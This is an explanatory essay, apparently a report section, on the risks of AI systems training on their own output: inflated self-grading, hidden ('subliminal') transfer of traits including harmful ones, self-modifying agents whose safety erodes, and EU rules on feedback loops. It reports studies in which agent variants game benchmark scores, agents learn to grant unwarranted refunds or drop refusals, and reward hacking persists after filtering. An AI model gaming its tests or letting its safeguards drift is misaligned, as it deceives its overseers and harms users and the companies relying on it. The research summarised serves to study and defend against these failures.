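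Human-checked samples offer more protection, because they can reveal that the judge's scores no longer reflect the quality of the answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, supplying the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the late collapse. For tasks without an answer key, people would have to grade a random sample from each round. A small sample can expose a large failure. If people had checked 50 answers from Zhou's trained model, they would have found about 10 right, whereas the judge's scores implied 47. Detecting smaller changes takes more grading, since measuring the share of good answers to within five percentage points can require nearly 400 judgments. The graders also need enough time and expertise to check the substance of the answers. Zhou cites research in which people, like models, sometimes preferred a convincing answer to a correct one.

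Fixed written principles let outsiders see and dispute what the developer wants, but they do less to prevent errors. Rewording them can correct a fault that someone has already noticed. Bai and colleagues reworded theirs to discourage harsh answers, and the chatbot seemed to improve. However, the model still decides whether an answer meets the principles. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that models acting as judges favoured their own output even when given written criteria.

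It would be reasonable to let a model grade its own answers if people also grade a sample from every round and their grades never enter the training data. If the model's scores rise for several rounds and the human grades do not, the developer should stop and return to an earlier copy. For a writing assistant, a few hundred comparisons by ordinary readers may be enough. For a model that gives medical advice, clinicians need to check its claims against the evidence, and if the developer can't find enough clinicians, the model should not judge its own advice.

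## Traits that pass unnoticed through a model's own data

People who grade a sample of a model's output can catch mistakes that the model misses when judging its own work, but they can't catch a trait that leaves no visible mark on the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a language model can come to prefer owls by training on lists of numbers. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

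### Owls and numbers

The team used two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from OpenAI. One copy, the teacher, received a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. The teacher then continued 30,000 short lists of random numbers, and a filter discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23–38% of the replies in the team's number experiments. The team drew 10,000 of the remaining replies and fine-tuned the second copy, the student, on them without the owl prompt.

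The model named owls as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and over 60% afterwards, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. A control model trained on numbers from a copy without the owl prompt showed no such change. Preferences also passed through short computer programs, though less strongly than through numbers.

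To make a harmful teacher, the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on code with hidden security holes, which tends to make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. This teacher then wrote either numbers or step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. The team removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and solutions that were wrong or showed any sign of bad intent. Students trained on what remained gave harmful answers to ordinary questions up to about 10% of the time. The original model gave none, and students of harmless teachers gave them less than 1% of the time. Hughes took the headline of *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* from one of the harmful answers.

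### Why the starting point matters

The traits passed easily between copies of the same model and mostly failed to pass between different models. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference. Its weights move by

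δ = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never moves it away from the teacher, whatever text it trains on. If the teacher acquired its trait by a small step that reduced some loss, such as a penalty for not choosing owls, the student's step can't increase that loss and usually reduces it.

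Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. The numbers it outputs depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends on b alone. Training the teacher to like owls raises b by 0.2, which also raises its numbers by 0.2. Training the student to copy that increase raises a and b by 0.1 each, because both affect the numbers equally. The student now has half of the teacher's preference for owls. If the student's numbers depended on a − b instead, copying the same increase would lower b and make the student like owls less. In a real network, the starting weights determine how the outputs relate to the preference, so copying the teacher may change the preference in either direction if the student has different starting weights.

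The theorem assumes identical starting weights and a single small step, whereas real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect lasts over many steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs that had nothing to do with digits. A student with the same starting weights learned to copy only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then identified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Its training steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would have improved digit recognition, but 78% of them leaned slightly that way. When Kitkana and Arora removed this lean, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still copied the extra outputs just as well.

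The theorem gives the direction of the step but not its size, and JΔ can be close to zero. In one of Zhang and Chen's experiments, the teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, and the student copied only the teacher's answers about handwritten digits. A narrow network of the simplest kind picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, while a convolutional network, a type designed for images, picked up almost none.

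Self-training usually meets the condition of a shared starting point. If a model trains on text it has just written, with no special prompt and no change to its weights in between, Δ is zero and there is nothing to pass on. The risk arises when the model that wrote the text has changed since the learner's starting point. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned R1-Zero's base model on rewritten reasoning from R1-Zero. The theorem also complicates the advice to return to an earlier copy when training goes wrong, because any text the developer keeps from the faulty model may bring the fault back.

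### Which models and traits

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the basic result but found that it varied a great deal. In their most striking case, a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights was trained on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump. It then named him as its favourite politician about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. But models trained on numbers from teachers that favoured certain animals sometimes chose those animals less often, and Ministral showed almost no effect with any trait. Lists of chess moves transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did. Restricting the numbers to a single digit made the effect stronger, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

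*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives what is probably the best explanation so far of how a trait passes from teacher to student. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to the activations each time can change how the model behaves. Blank and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You love cats" works largely like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the student's training data, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

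A vector of this kind has a meaningful effect on the favourite animal and accidental effects on everything else, including numbers. The filter removes the meaningful effect from the data but leaves the accidental ones. These differ between models, so another model can't learn the trait from them. Some traits also lack a vector strong enough to change behaviour. In Qwen, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model choose those animals, and students did not acquire those preferences.

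Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are more sceptical. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. They found that the effect was strongest at a particular add-on size, which varied by animal, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The figure for the original model was 8.9%.

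Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of animal preferences when they trained all the weights, so a company that trains its main models this way may largely avoid the problem, but it would be unwise to rely on this. The original GPT-4.1 results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public and may have involved training all the weights. The small digit networks acquired their teacher's ability when all their weights were trained. Blank and colleagues found that students could still learn a steering vector under full training, though more weakly and less consistently.

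### Harmful traits, grades and mixed data

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied harmful traits under methods closer to those developers use. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful advice or criticism about medicine or sport. They then used these teachers to train fresh copies of the original model, the students, in three ways. The table gives the share of the students' answers that were coherent but harmful. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

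| What the student learned from | General requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Its own text, with the teacher's probability for each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's text and its full probabilities for every token | 71.5% | 31.8% |

When the teachers answered general requests, another language model removed the harmful answers. It may have missed some mildly bad advice, which could explain part of the high rates in the first column. Mathematics is a cleaner test because it leaves little room for bad advice. The effect there was much smaller, even with over six times as many examples, but it did not disappear. In another test, the students read standard reference solutions, which the teachers had not written, and matched the teachers' probabilities for each token. The students still gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time.

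A model can also pass on a trait through the grades it gives. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a student trained only on its own outputs, which were scored by a judge with a hidden trait. The student saw nothing the judge wrote, yet it acquired the trait from how the judge ranked its attempts. The transfer stopped when Kim and Choi removed the difference between this judge's scores and those of a judge without the trait. A model that grades its successor's answers could therefore pass on other traits as well as its blind spots.

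Selecting data can create a preference even without a teacher model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, started with truly random numbers and calculated which ones would push a model towards or away from a chosen animal. They changed the model's stated favourite by leaving selected numbers out of the training. The result is preliminary, and the useful numbers varied between models and even between training runs. Still, it means that what a filter removes can also affect what a model learns.

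Developers usually mix self-generated data with other material, which can strengthen a hidden trait instead of diluting it. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of this. The bad examples showed a model cheating on programming tasks, always after an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. A model trained on these alone gave harmful answers 7% of the time, about the same as before training. When the team added clean examples without that instruction, reducing the bad ones to 20% of the data, the rate rose to 16% with the instruction present but did not change under an ordinary prompt.

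Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples teach the model to connect the bad behaviour with the instruction, because the instruction distinguishes the bad examples from the clean ones. They saw the same pattern with subliminal traits. The pattern requires some feature that marks the bad examples, so mixing in clean data may well dilute a trait when the bad examples have no such marker. Vo and colleagues regard it as an open question whether traits survive when a model learns from many sources.

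### Planted and accidental traits

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers planted the traits deliberately, which developers don't normally do in commercial models. This is a fair reason to doubt that the effect is common in ordinary self-training. The planted traits were also strong and simple, a limitation that Cloud and colleagues acknowledge, according to the journal's press release on Nature Asia. An accidental trait may be too weak to pass through the data, or too complicated for a single steering vector to capture.

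However, the theorem applies to any small change in the weights, including the unintended changes that training often produces, such as the habit of writing "python" that a faulty checker had rewarded. Askin and colleagues also cite research on reward hacking in a company's real training environments, where removing the cheating episodes from the data did not remove the harmful behaviour they led to.

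Planting a trait also makes it far easier to find. The researchers knew to ask about owls, but a developer whose model picked up a trait by accident would not know what to ask about. The experiments therefore show that hidden transfer can happen, but provide little evidence of how often it does.

### Testing the model as well as the data

Reading or filtering self-generated data can't prove that it is free of hidden traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The signal must be in the data, or the student model couldn't learn it. But its meaning depends on the weights of one model, so a human reader can't recognize it.

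Scrambling the data may help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers in each reply destroys the signal, and that rewording can too. But shuffling the steps of a mathematical proof would ruin it, and the rewording has to come from a model without the trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano reworded ordinary text while it had a planted preference. Its rewordings were faithful and passed strict filters, but two of the five preferences tested still transferred strongly.

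The developer therefore has to test the trained model too, and under more than one prompt. Vo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to prefer owls and had it write numbers for a fresh copy of the original, which then wrote numbers for the next copy, and so on for ten generations. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, whereas the original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. (They had picked two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so the typical chain may do worse.)

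When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation model never mentioned owls. Its activations were still shifted in the direction of the first teacher's, and adding that shift to the original model made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers. A developer who tested only without the system prompt would have concluded that the model didn't have the trait. But measuring the shift required the original teachers, so the method can only confirm a trait that someone already suspects.

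A ban on self-generated data would rule out the case where hidden transfer is strongest. Developers could get much of the same protection by generating the data with an unrelated model, though they would also import that model's mistakes. This may not work, because Vo and colleagues cite evidence that traits can pass between different kinds of model through ordinary language.

A less drastic rule would require developers to run a trial before training on any large batch of self-generated data. The developer would fine-tune one spare copy of the model on about 10,000 of the examples and another on data from the unaltered original, then compare the two copies' behavior on a wide range of questions and system prompts. In the published experiments, that many examples was often enough to reveal a strong trait. The developer would also need to repeat the tests on the finished model, because Clarke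 and colleagues found that examples that are harmless alone can be harmful in a mixture.

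## Agents that change themselves while in use

A developer can test a batch of self-generated data before training on it only if training pauses between rounds. Some agents change themselves as they work, and no person reviews one change before the next. They may retrain their weights, save notes for later tasks, or edit the code around the model, including its tools and the order in which it uses them. People can read notes and code more easily than weights, but may still fail to predict what a change will do.

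### Changing the weights: SEAL

Fine-tuning a model on a short text can teach it little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on encyclopaedia-style passages, then asked it questions about them without showing it the passages. It answered 33.5% correctly, compared with 32.7% before training. Students often learn more from a text by rewriting it as notes, and the team's system, SEAL, trains a model to do something similar.

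SEAL has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, which the team calls a self-edit. The system fine-tunes the model on this material, then tests the changed model on questions about the passage. If θ stands for the model's weights and E for the self-edit, the inner loop computes

θ′ = FineTune(θ, E),

and the reward depends on how well the model with weights θ′ answers.

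The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. In each round, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the inner loop tests each one separately. The system then goes back to θ and fine-tunes it to write self-edits like the one that worked best for each passage. The 250 trials in a round would take two to three hours if run one after another, at 30 to 45 seconds each.

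| Training material | Right answers, one passage at a time | Right answers, 200 passages at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's implications, without the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After two rounds, the model wrote better training material for itself than GPT-4.1 did, although further rounds added little. The passages still supplied the facts, and the questions that determined the reward also came from outside the model. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could eventually write its own questions, but it would then be writing both its training material and the test used to reward it.

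In a second experiment, a small Llama model chose how to transform a few example puzzles into training data and which training settings to use. The outer loop raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5%. The test had only eight puzzles, which the team picked because the model could solve them with the right settings. The model solved all eight when people chose the settings.

SEAL also gradually became less accurate on earlier passages when the team gave it a series of passages and retrained it after each one, though its accuracy never collapsed completely. Each update changes weights that older knowledge also depends on, and the reward depends only on the newest passage. Zweiger and colleagues propose adding a penalty for getting worse at earlier tasks. The narrow reward could also affect safety, because a reward for learning a passage would not fall if the model stopped refusing dangerous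 requests.

SEAL's model has less freedom than "self-adapting" may suggest. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that the model supplies only data and settings to a fixed training procedure, whereas a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system.

### Changing the code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

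The system starts with one coding agent, built around an Anthropic model whose weights never change. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It reads the logs of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. This produces a second agent, which can do the same.

The system keeps an archive of these agents. A new agent first attempts ten tasks, and the system discards it if it can no longer edit code. Otherwise it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system then tests stronger agents on more tasks, up to 200 for the best. When choosing the next parent, it favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being chosen.

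Keeping weaker agents was useful. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored below their parents. When the team kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. In another comparison, the original agent made all the changes, and the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the agents were also getting better at improving themselves.

After about two weeks and 80 new agents, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, the test of software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The best agents could edit files more precisely, make several attempts at a task and have a model choose among them. These changes also helped when the agents used other models. With a newer Anthropic model, the SWE-bench score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. However, some variants gamed the score.

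Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. They set time limits, restricted network access, recorded each change, and never used the agents for real software development. They report no harmful behaviour, but warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could make an agent less safe over many generations.

The agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. They improved the software around a model but did not build a successor to the model. Later systems have fewer restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that modifies them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a job.

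### Changing the notes

Saving notes is the cheapest way for an agent to change, because it needs no training. In a system called ReasoningBank, the agent finishes a task, writes a short summary of what it learned and adds it to a memory, M. When a new task x arrives, the system finds the most relevant notes, M(x), and puts them in the prompt. The agent's output is then

y = f(x, M(x)),

where f is the unchanged model. The agent's behaviour can still change a great deal as M grows.

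### Safety before and after

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-change that leads to undesirable or harmful results "misevolution." They tested changes to an agent's weights, notes, tools and workflow (the arrangement of steps in which the agent uses its model).

None of the systems tested was designed to become less safe. To study changes to weights, the tests compared several models before and after self-training, including models trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model writes its own programming tasks, and SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer through increasingly difficult exercises. To study changes to notes, the tests used SE-Agent, which fixed software bugs for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. To study changes to workflow, they used AFlow, which spent 20 rounds searching for the best way to organise a coding job.

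| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B base model) | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B coding model) | Refused to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% | – |
| Weights (SEAgent) | Completed unsafe actions | 39.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Notes (SE-Agent) | Refused to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
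| Notes (SE-Agent) | Succeeded in writing it | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refused to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Succeeded in writing it | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The result for SE-Agent is the most worrying, since it began with an almost perfect record and its weights never changed. Several of the other systems were not very safe to begin with.

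AFlow's final workflow had the model make three attempts and then select one. This alone could explain most of the fall in refusals. If each attempt independently ended in refusal 36.3% of the time, and the selector always preferred an answer to a refusal, 0.363³, or 4.8%, of requests would end in refusal. The measured figure was 5.6%. Attempts by the same model aren't really independent, so the close match may be partly luck. But the calculation shows how a step that makes sense for coding can remove a safeguard without making the model more willing to do harm.

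To test tools, the team had agents build one for a harmless job, then gave them a similar job with a security risk, such as unpacking a file that might overwrite parts of the system. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, though this test had no before-and-after comparison. In a separate test, the agents had to package public software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. When told to check for danger before starting, it refused 69.0% of the time, the largest improvement from any fix.

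The other repairs were also simple. The team gave the Absolute Zero model extra safety training, told SE-Agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules, and told AFlow's selector to consider safety. Each repair improved safety, but none restored it to its original level.

### Learning the wrong lesson from success

An agent that learns from approval can become less safe even when no one attacks it. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that saved its experiences. It behaved safely until about round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

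That conclusion was correct, so the problem is hard to avoid. Customers who get money they aren't owed will probably be pleased, and those who are refused it may complain. The company that pays for the refunds gives no rating. An agent that learns only from ratings will therefore tend to learn to give money away, even if every rating is honest.

The team also wrote 40 short histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which a shortcut had earned approval, and gave them to seven leading models as memories. The models took the harmful shortcut 71.8% of the time on average, but never did so without the memories. In one case, a medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked before. Telling the models to treat memories as references reduced the rate to 51.4%. The team designed the histories to mislead, so these figures show how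 easily models can learn a bad lesson, not how often they would encounter one.

Notes can also do harm even when nothing in them is misleading. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect notes only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful tasks. All seven models became less safe on all three tests. On one set of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17% to 23%.

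The researchers traced the decline to what the notes contained. An agent that completes only harmless tasks collects many examples of how to act and none of when to refuse. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agents less safe. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers replaced the notes with ordinary instructions of the same length, and GPT-4o's rate was 38%, almost the same as at the start. Safety did not recover over time, and it kept falling in runs of more than 800 steps.

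Agents became safer when they could save their refusals too, but they also began to refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between safety and usefulness, at least with current methods.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant could change its instructions, memory or tools during ordinary tasks. The researchers then froze it and compared it with a copy that had never changed. With three recent models, the assistant that changed itself usually completed more tasks, but it also caused harm that the unchanged copy avoided. In one example, it learned from feedback on one task and later disclosed access information that the recipient didn't need. The researchers searched for tasks that would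 produce such failures, so the benchmark doesn't show how common they are.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that existing studies don't establish how common drift is in ordinary use, without an attacker. It recommends giving agents a stream of harmless tasks, checking them with a fixed set of safety tests, and recording which changes the system accepted and rejected. The experiments with harmless notes come fairly close to this, but they used simulated environments.

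### Must a closed society of agents become unsafe?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that a society of AI agents can't combine continuous self-change, complete isolation from people, and safety that never declines. Moltbook is a social network whose members are AI agents.

The first part of the argument applies the data-processing inequality to safety. If each round depends only on the agents' current state, the agents can't gain information about human standards from one another. But the inequality still holds if they keep all the information they started with, so it doesn't prove that they must lose any.

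The second part is meant to show why they would. A rare kind of safe behaviour may be missing from a round's training data by chance, like the rare phrases in the example of model collapse. Wang and colleagues assume that when neither the behaviour nor anything similar appears in the data, its expected probability shrinks by a fraction η, apart from a small error term. With η = 10%, ten such rounds would leave about 35% of the original probability.

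The argument depends mostly on this assumption, which may often be false. A model might refuse a rare dangerous request because of a general tendency that it also exercises on more common requests. The paper's title says that safety is "always vanishing", but its formal result is only that isolated systems "typically" become less safe.

Moltbook doesn't meet the condition of isolation. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write the files that set the beliefs, personalities and posting rules of Moltbook's agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that the most dramatic posts, including anti-human manifestos and the founding of a religion, came overwhelmingly from agents that showed strong signs of direct human prompting. Wang and colleagues use these kinds of posts as evidence of what happens without people.

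Their experiments are more relevant. Two self-changing systems based on Qwen3-8B ran for 20 rounds, and both became less truthful and easier to provoke into harmful answers. In the system that retrained its weights, the average harm score under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Safety did get worse, but it was poor to begin with, and two systems built on one small model can't show that this happens to all self-changing systems.

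Still, the theorem's premise that agents are isolated is more realistic than it looks, because they need to be cut off only from outside information about safety. A system can meet that condition even with an excellent outside check on its abilities. Absolute Zero's Python check and SWE-bench both test whether code works, not whether the model should have written it. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Absolute Zero, which learns from rewards rather than simply copying its own outputs, but Absolute Zero's models became less safe anyway.

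The argument also gives a reason to keep the original agent. The inequality assumes that each round depends only on the current agents. If a frozen copy of the first version also judges each change, information that the current agents have lost can come back. The copy adds no new information about human standards, but it can help preserve what the agents started with. Wang and colleagues recommend regular comparisons with the original model, a way to return to an earlier version, and outside checks by rules or people. The survey likewise treats their result as a constraint on design, not a universal law.

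### Conditions for permission

A rule that covers only training would miss much of the danger, because SE-Agent's refusals fell by 45 percentage points without any training. Permission rules should therefore cover every change that lasts beyond the current task, whether to weights, notes or code. Three conditions seem reasonable for an agent that could do serious harm, apart from any legal duties on products that keep learning.

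The first is a frozen copy of the whole agent, including its notes and tools, stored where the agent can't edit it. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping versions that have passed safety tests, along with a reliable way to return to them. Restoring an old version limits the damage, but it won't recover refunds already paid or private information already sent.

The second is a safety test of each new version before it goes into use. The developer should compare the new version with the frozen copy as well as the previous version. If a test allows a loss of one percentage point per update, an agent could lose 20 points in 20 updates and pass every time. The test also needs enough requests to show that failures are rare. If an agent handles 300 randomly chosen harmful requests without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 1%. With only 30 requests, the same result would show only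 that the rate is probably below about 10%.

An agent shouldn't choose the test used to evaluate it or learn from the results. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) warns that a robot that partly chooses its own tasks may get a misleadingly high score by avoiding tasks it would fail. In SEABench, the agents received feedback on whether they had completed their tasks but never saw their safety scores.

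Testing every note separately would be impractical for an agent that saves hundreds a day. The developer could hold new notes back and test them in batches, though the agent would then learn more slowly. Automatic checks on individual notes can also help. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that saved reusable procedures from a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe procedures, and 15 of those combinations caused harm when later given harmless tasks. For one agent, checking each procedure when it was saved and again when it was retrieved reduced the rate of harm in later tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%. The harm in these experiments began with an attacker, so the checks may work less well on a lesson such as "refunds please customers", which contains nothing obviously dangerous.

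The third condition is a limit on what the agent may change. The agent should not be able to edit its safety tests, the record of its changes, its access to other systems or the rule that decides which changes to accept. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its selection rule, and Zhang and colleagues suggest going further by including a permanent component that can evaluate the rest of the system and stop it. Hyperagents can rewrite the procedure that modifies them. If an agent can similarly rewrite its procedure for accepting changes, it should need a person's approval to do so.

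An assistant that remembers how its user likes dates written needs almost none of this, but a customer-service agent that can issue refunds needs all three conditions. A spending limit that the agent can't raise would protect the company even if the tests missed a problem.

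## Rules for products that keep learning after release

The European Union and the United States already have rules for some products that keep learning after release. The EU rules explicitly name one danger, the feedback loop, in which a system's decisions affect the data it receives next. This can happen even when people record the data honestly and accurately, because the system has influenced where they looked.

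### Patrols and crime records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studcies the feedback loop this creates with a simple model. A town has one patrol officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day, the software draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

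Suppose that both districts have the same amount of crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first recorded crime is equally likely to come from either district. If it comes from A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the officer goes to A two days out of three, and the next recorded crime has a two-thirds chance of coming from A. After ten recorded crimes, every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely. There is a 55% chance that one district accounts for at least eight of the ten, compared with 11% if the officer had chosen by tossing a coin.

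More data don't correct the error. A's share of patrols eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, A is as likely to end up with 5% of the patrols as with 50%. Starting with a longer history reduces this randomness but preserves any bias in that history. If uneven patrols in the past left 60 records from A and 40 from B, A's share will on average stay at 60%.

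If the chance of finding a crime on a visit differs even slightly between the two districts, the model eventually sends every patrol to one of them. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10% chance in district A and an 11% chance in district B. The result is correct, but it describes only the long run, and in this simple urn model the shift is extremely slow. If each district starts with 100 records, B gets only about two thirds of the patrols by the time A has 100,000.

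The drift is faster when the software forgets old records, as real systems do. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents, using estimates of drug use and giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Based on its share of crime, the first district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 days the model came to send all of them there.

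Using residents' crime reports is a partial remedy, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. If these reports are accurate and get half the weight, the paper's formula puts the first Oakland district's share at about 60%, which is much closer to the right figure but still too high.

Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some of the records from the district that gets more patrols. The software keeps each discovered crime with a probability equal to the other district's current share of patrols. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on 10% of days in both. That gives 90 records from A and 10 from B. The software keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves nine from each. They also applied this filter to a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other cities used. Its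 predictions then fluctuated around the right ratio, without any change to the program's internal workings.

The correction requires some patrols in both districts, because a district with no patrols produces no data to reweight. It also assumes that officers are equally likely to notice a given crime in either district. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime records are skewed by area and type of crime, and that the correction might fail as a result.

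### The EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act addresses this kind of loop in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must build these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. The duty doesn't depend on who produced the data, so it can apply even when people write every record.

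CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains the legal meaning of "high-risk". (CERRE is a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies.) A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law requires an independent body to assess, as it does for many medical devices. A system can also be high-risk if the Act lists its use. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, the listed uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Only the listed uses count, so a program that assigns patrols isn't high-risk merely because the police use it. A company may classify a system with a listed use as not high-risk if it judges that the system poses no significant risk of harm, but the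 authorities can overrule the company.

Software that ranks job applicants is a clearer case. It is on the list, and Ensign and colleagues point out that it gets feedback only on the people an employer hired. If it wrongly rejects a group of applicants, it gets no data on how well they would have done.

Before a provider releases a high-risk system, it must put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. CERRE describes such a modification as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Applied strictly, this rule could require a new assessment every time a learning system learned something important. Paragraph 4 of *Article 43* therefore makes an exception for changes to a learning system and its performance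 that the provider determined in advance, at the first assessment, and included in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered those changes.

For seven of the eight listed areas, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without a regulator or other outside body. A company that sells hiring software can therefore decide how much its product may change, judge that range acceptable and record its own approval. Biometric systems may need an outside assessor, and medical devices follow the procedure in medical device law.

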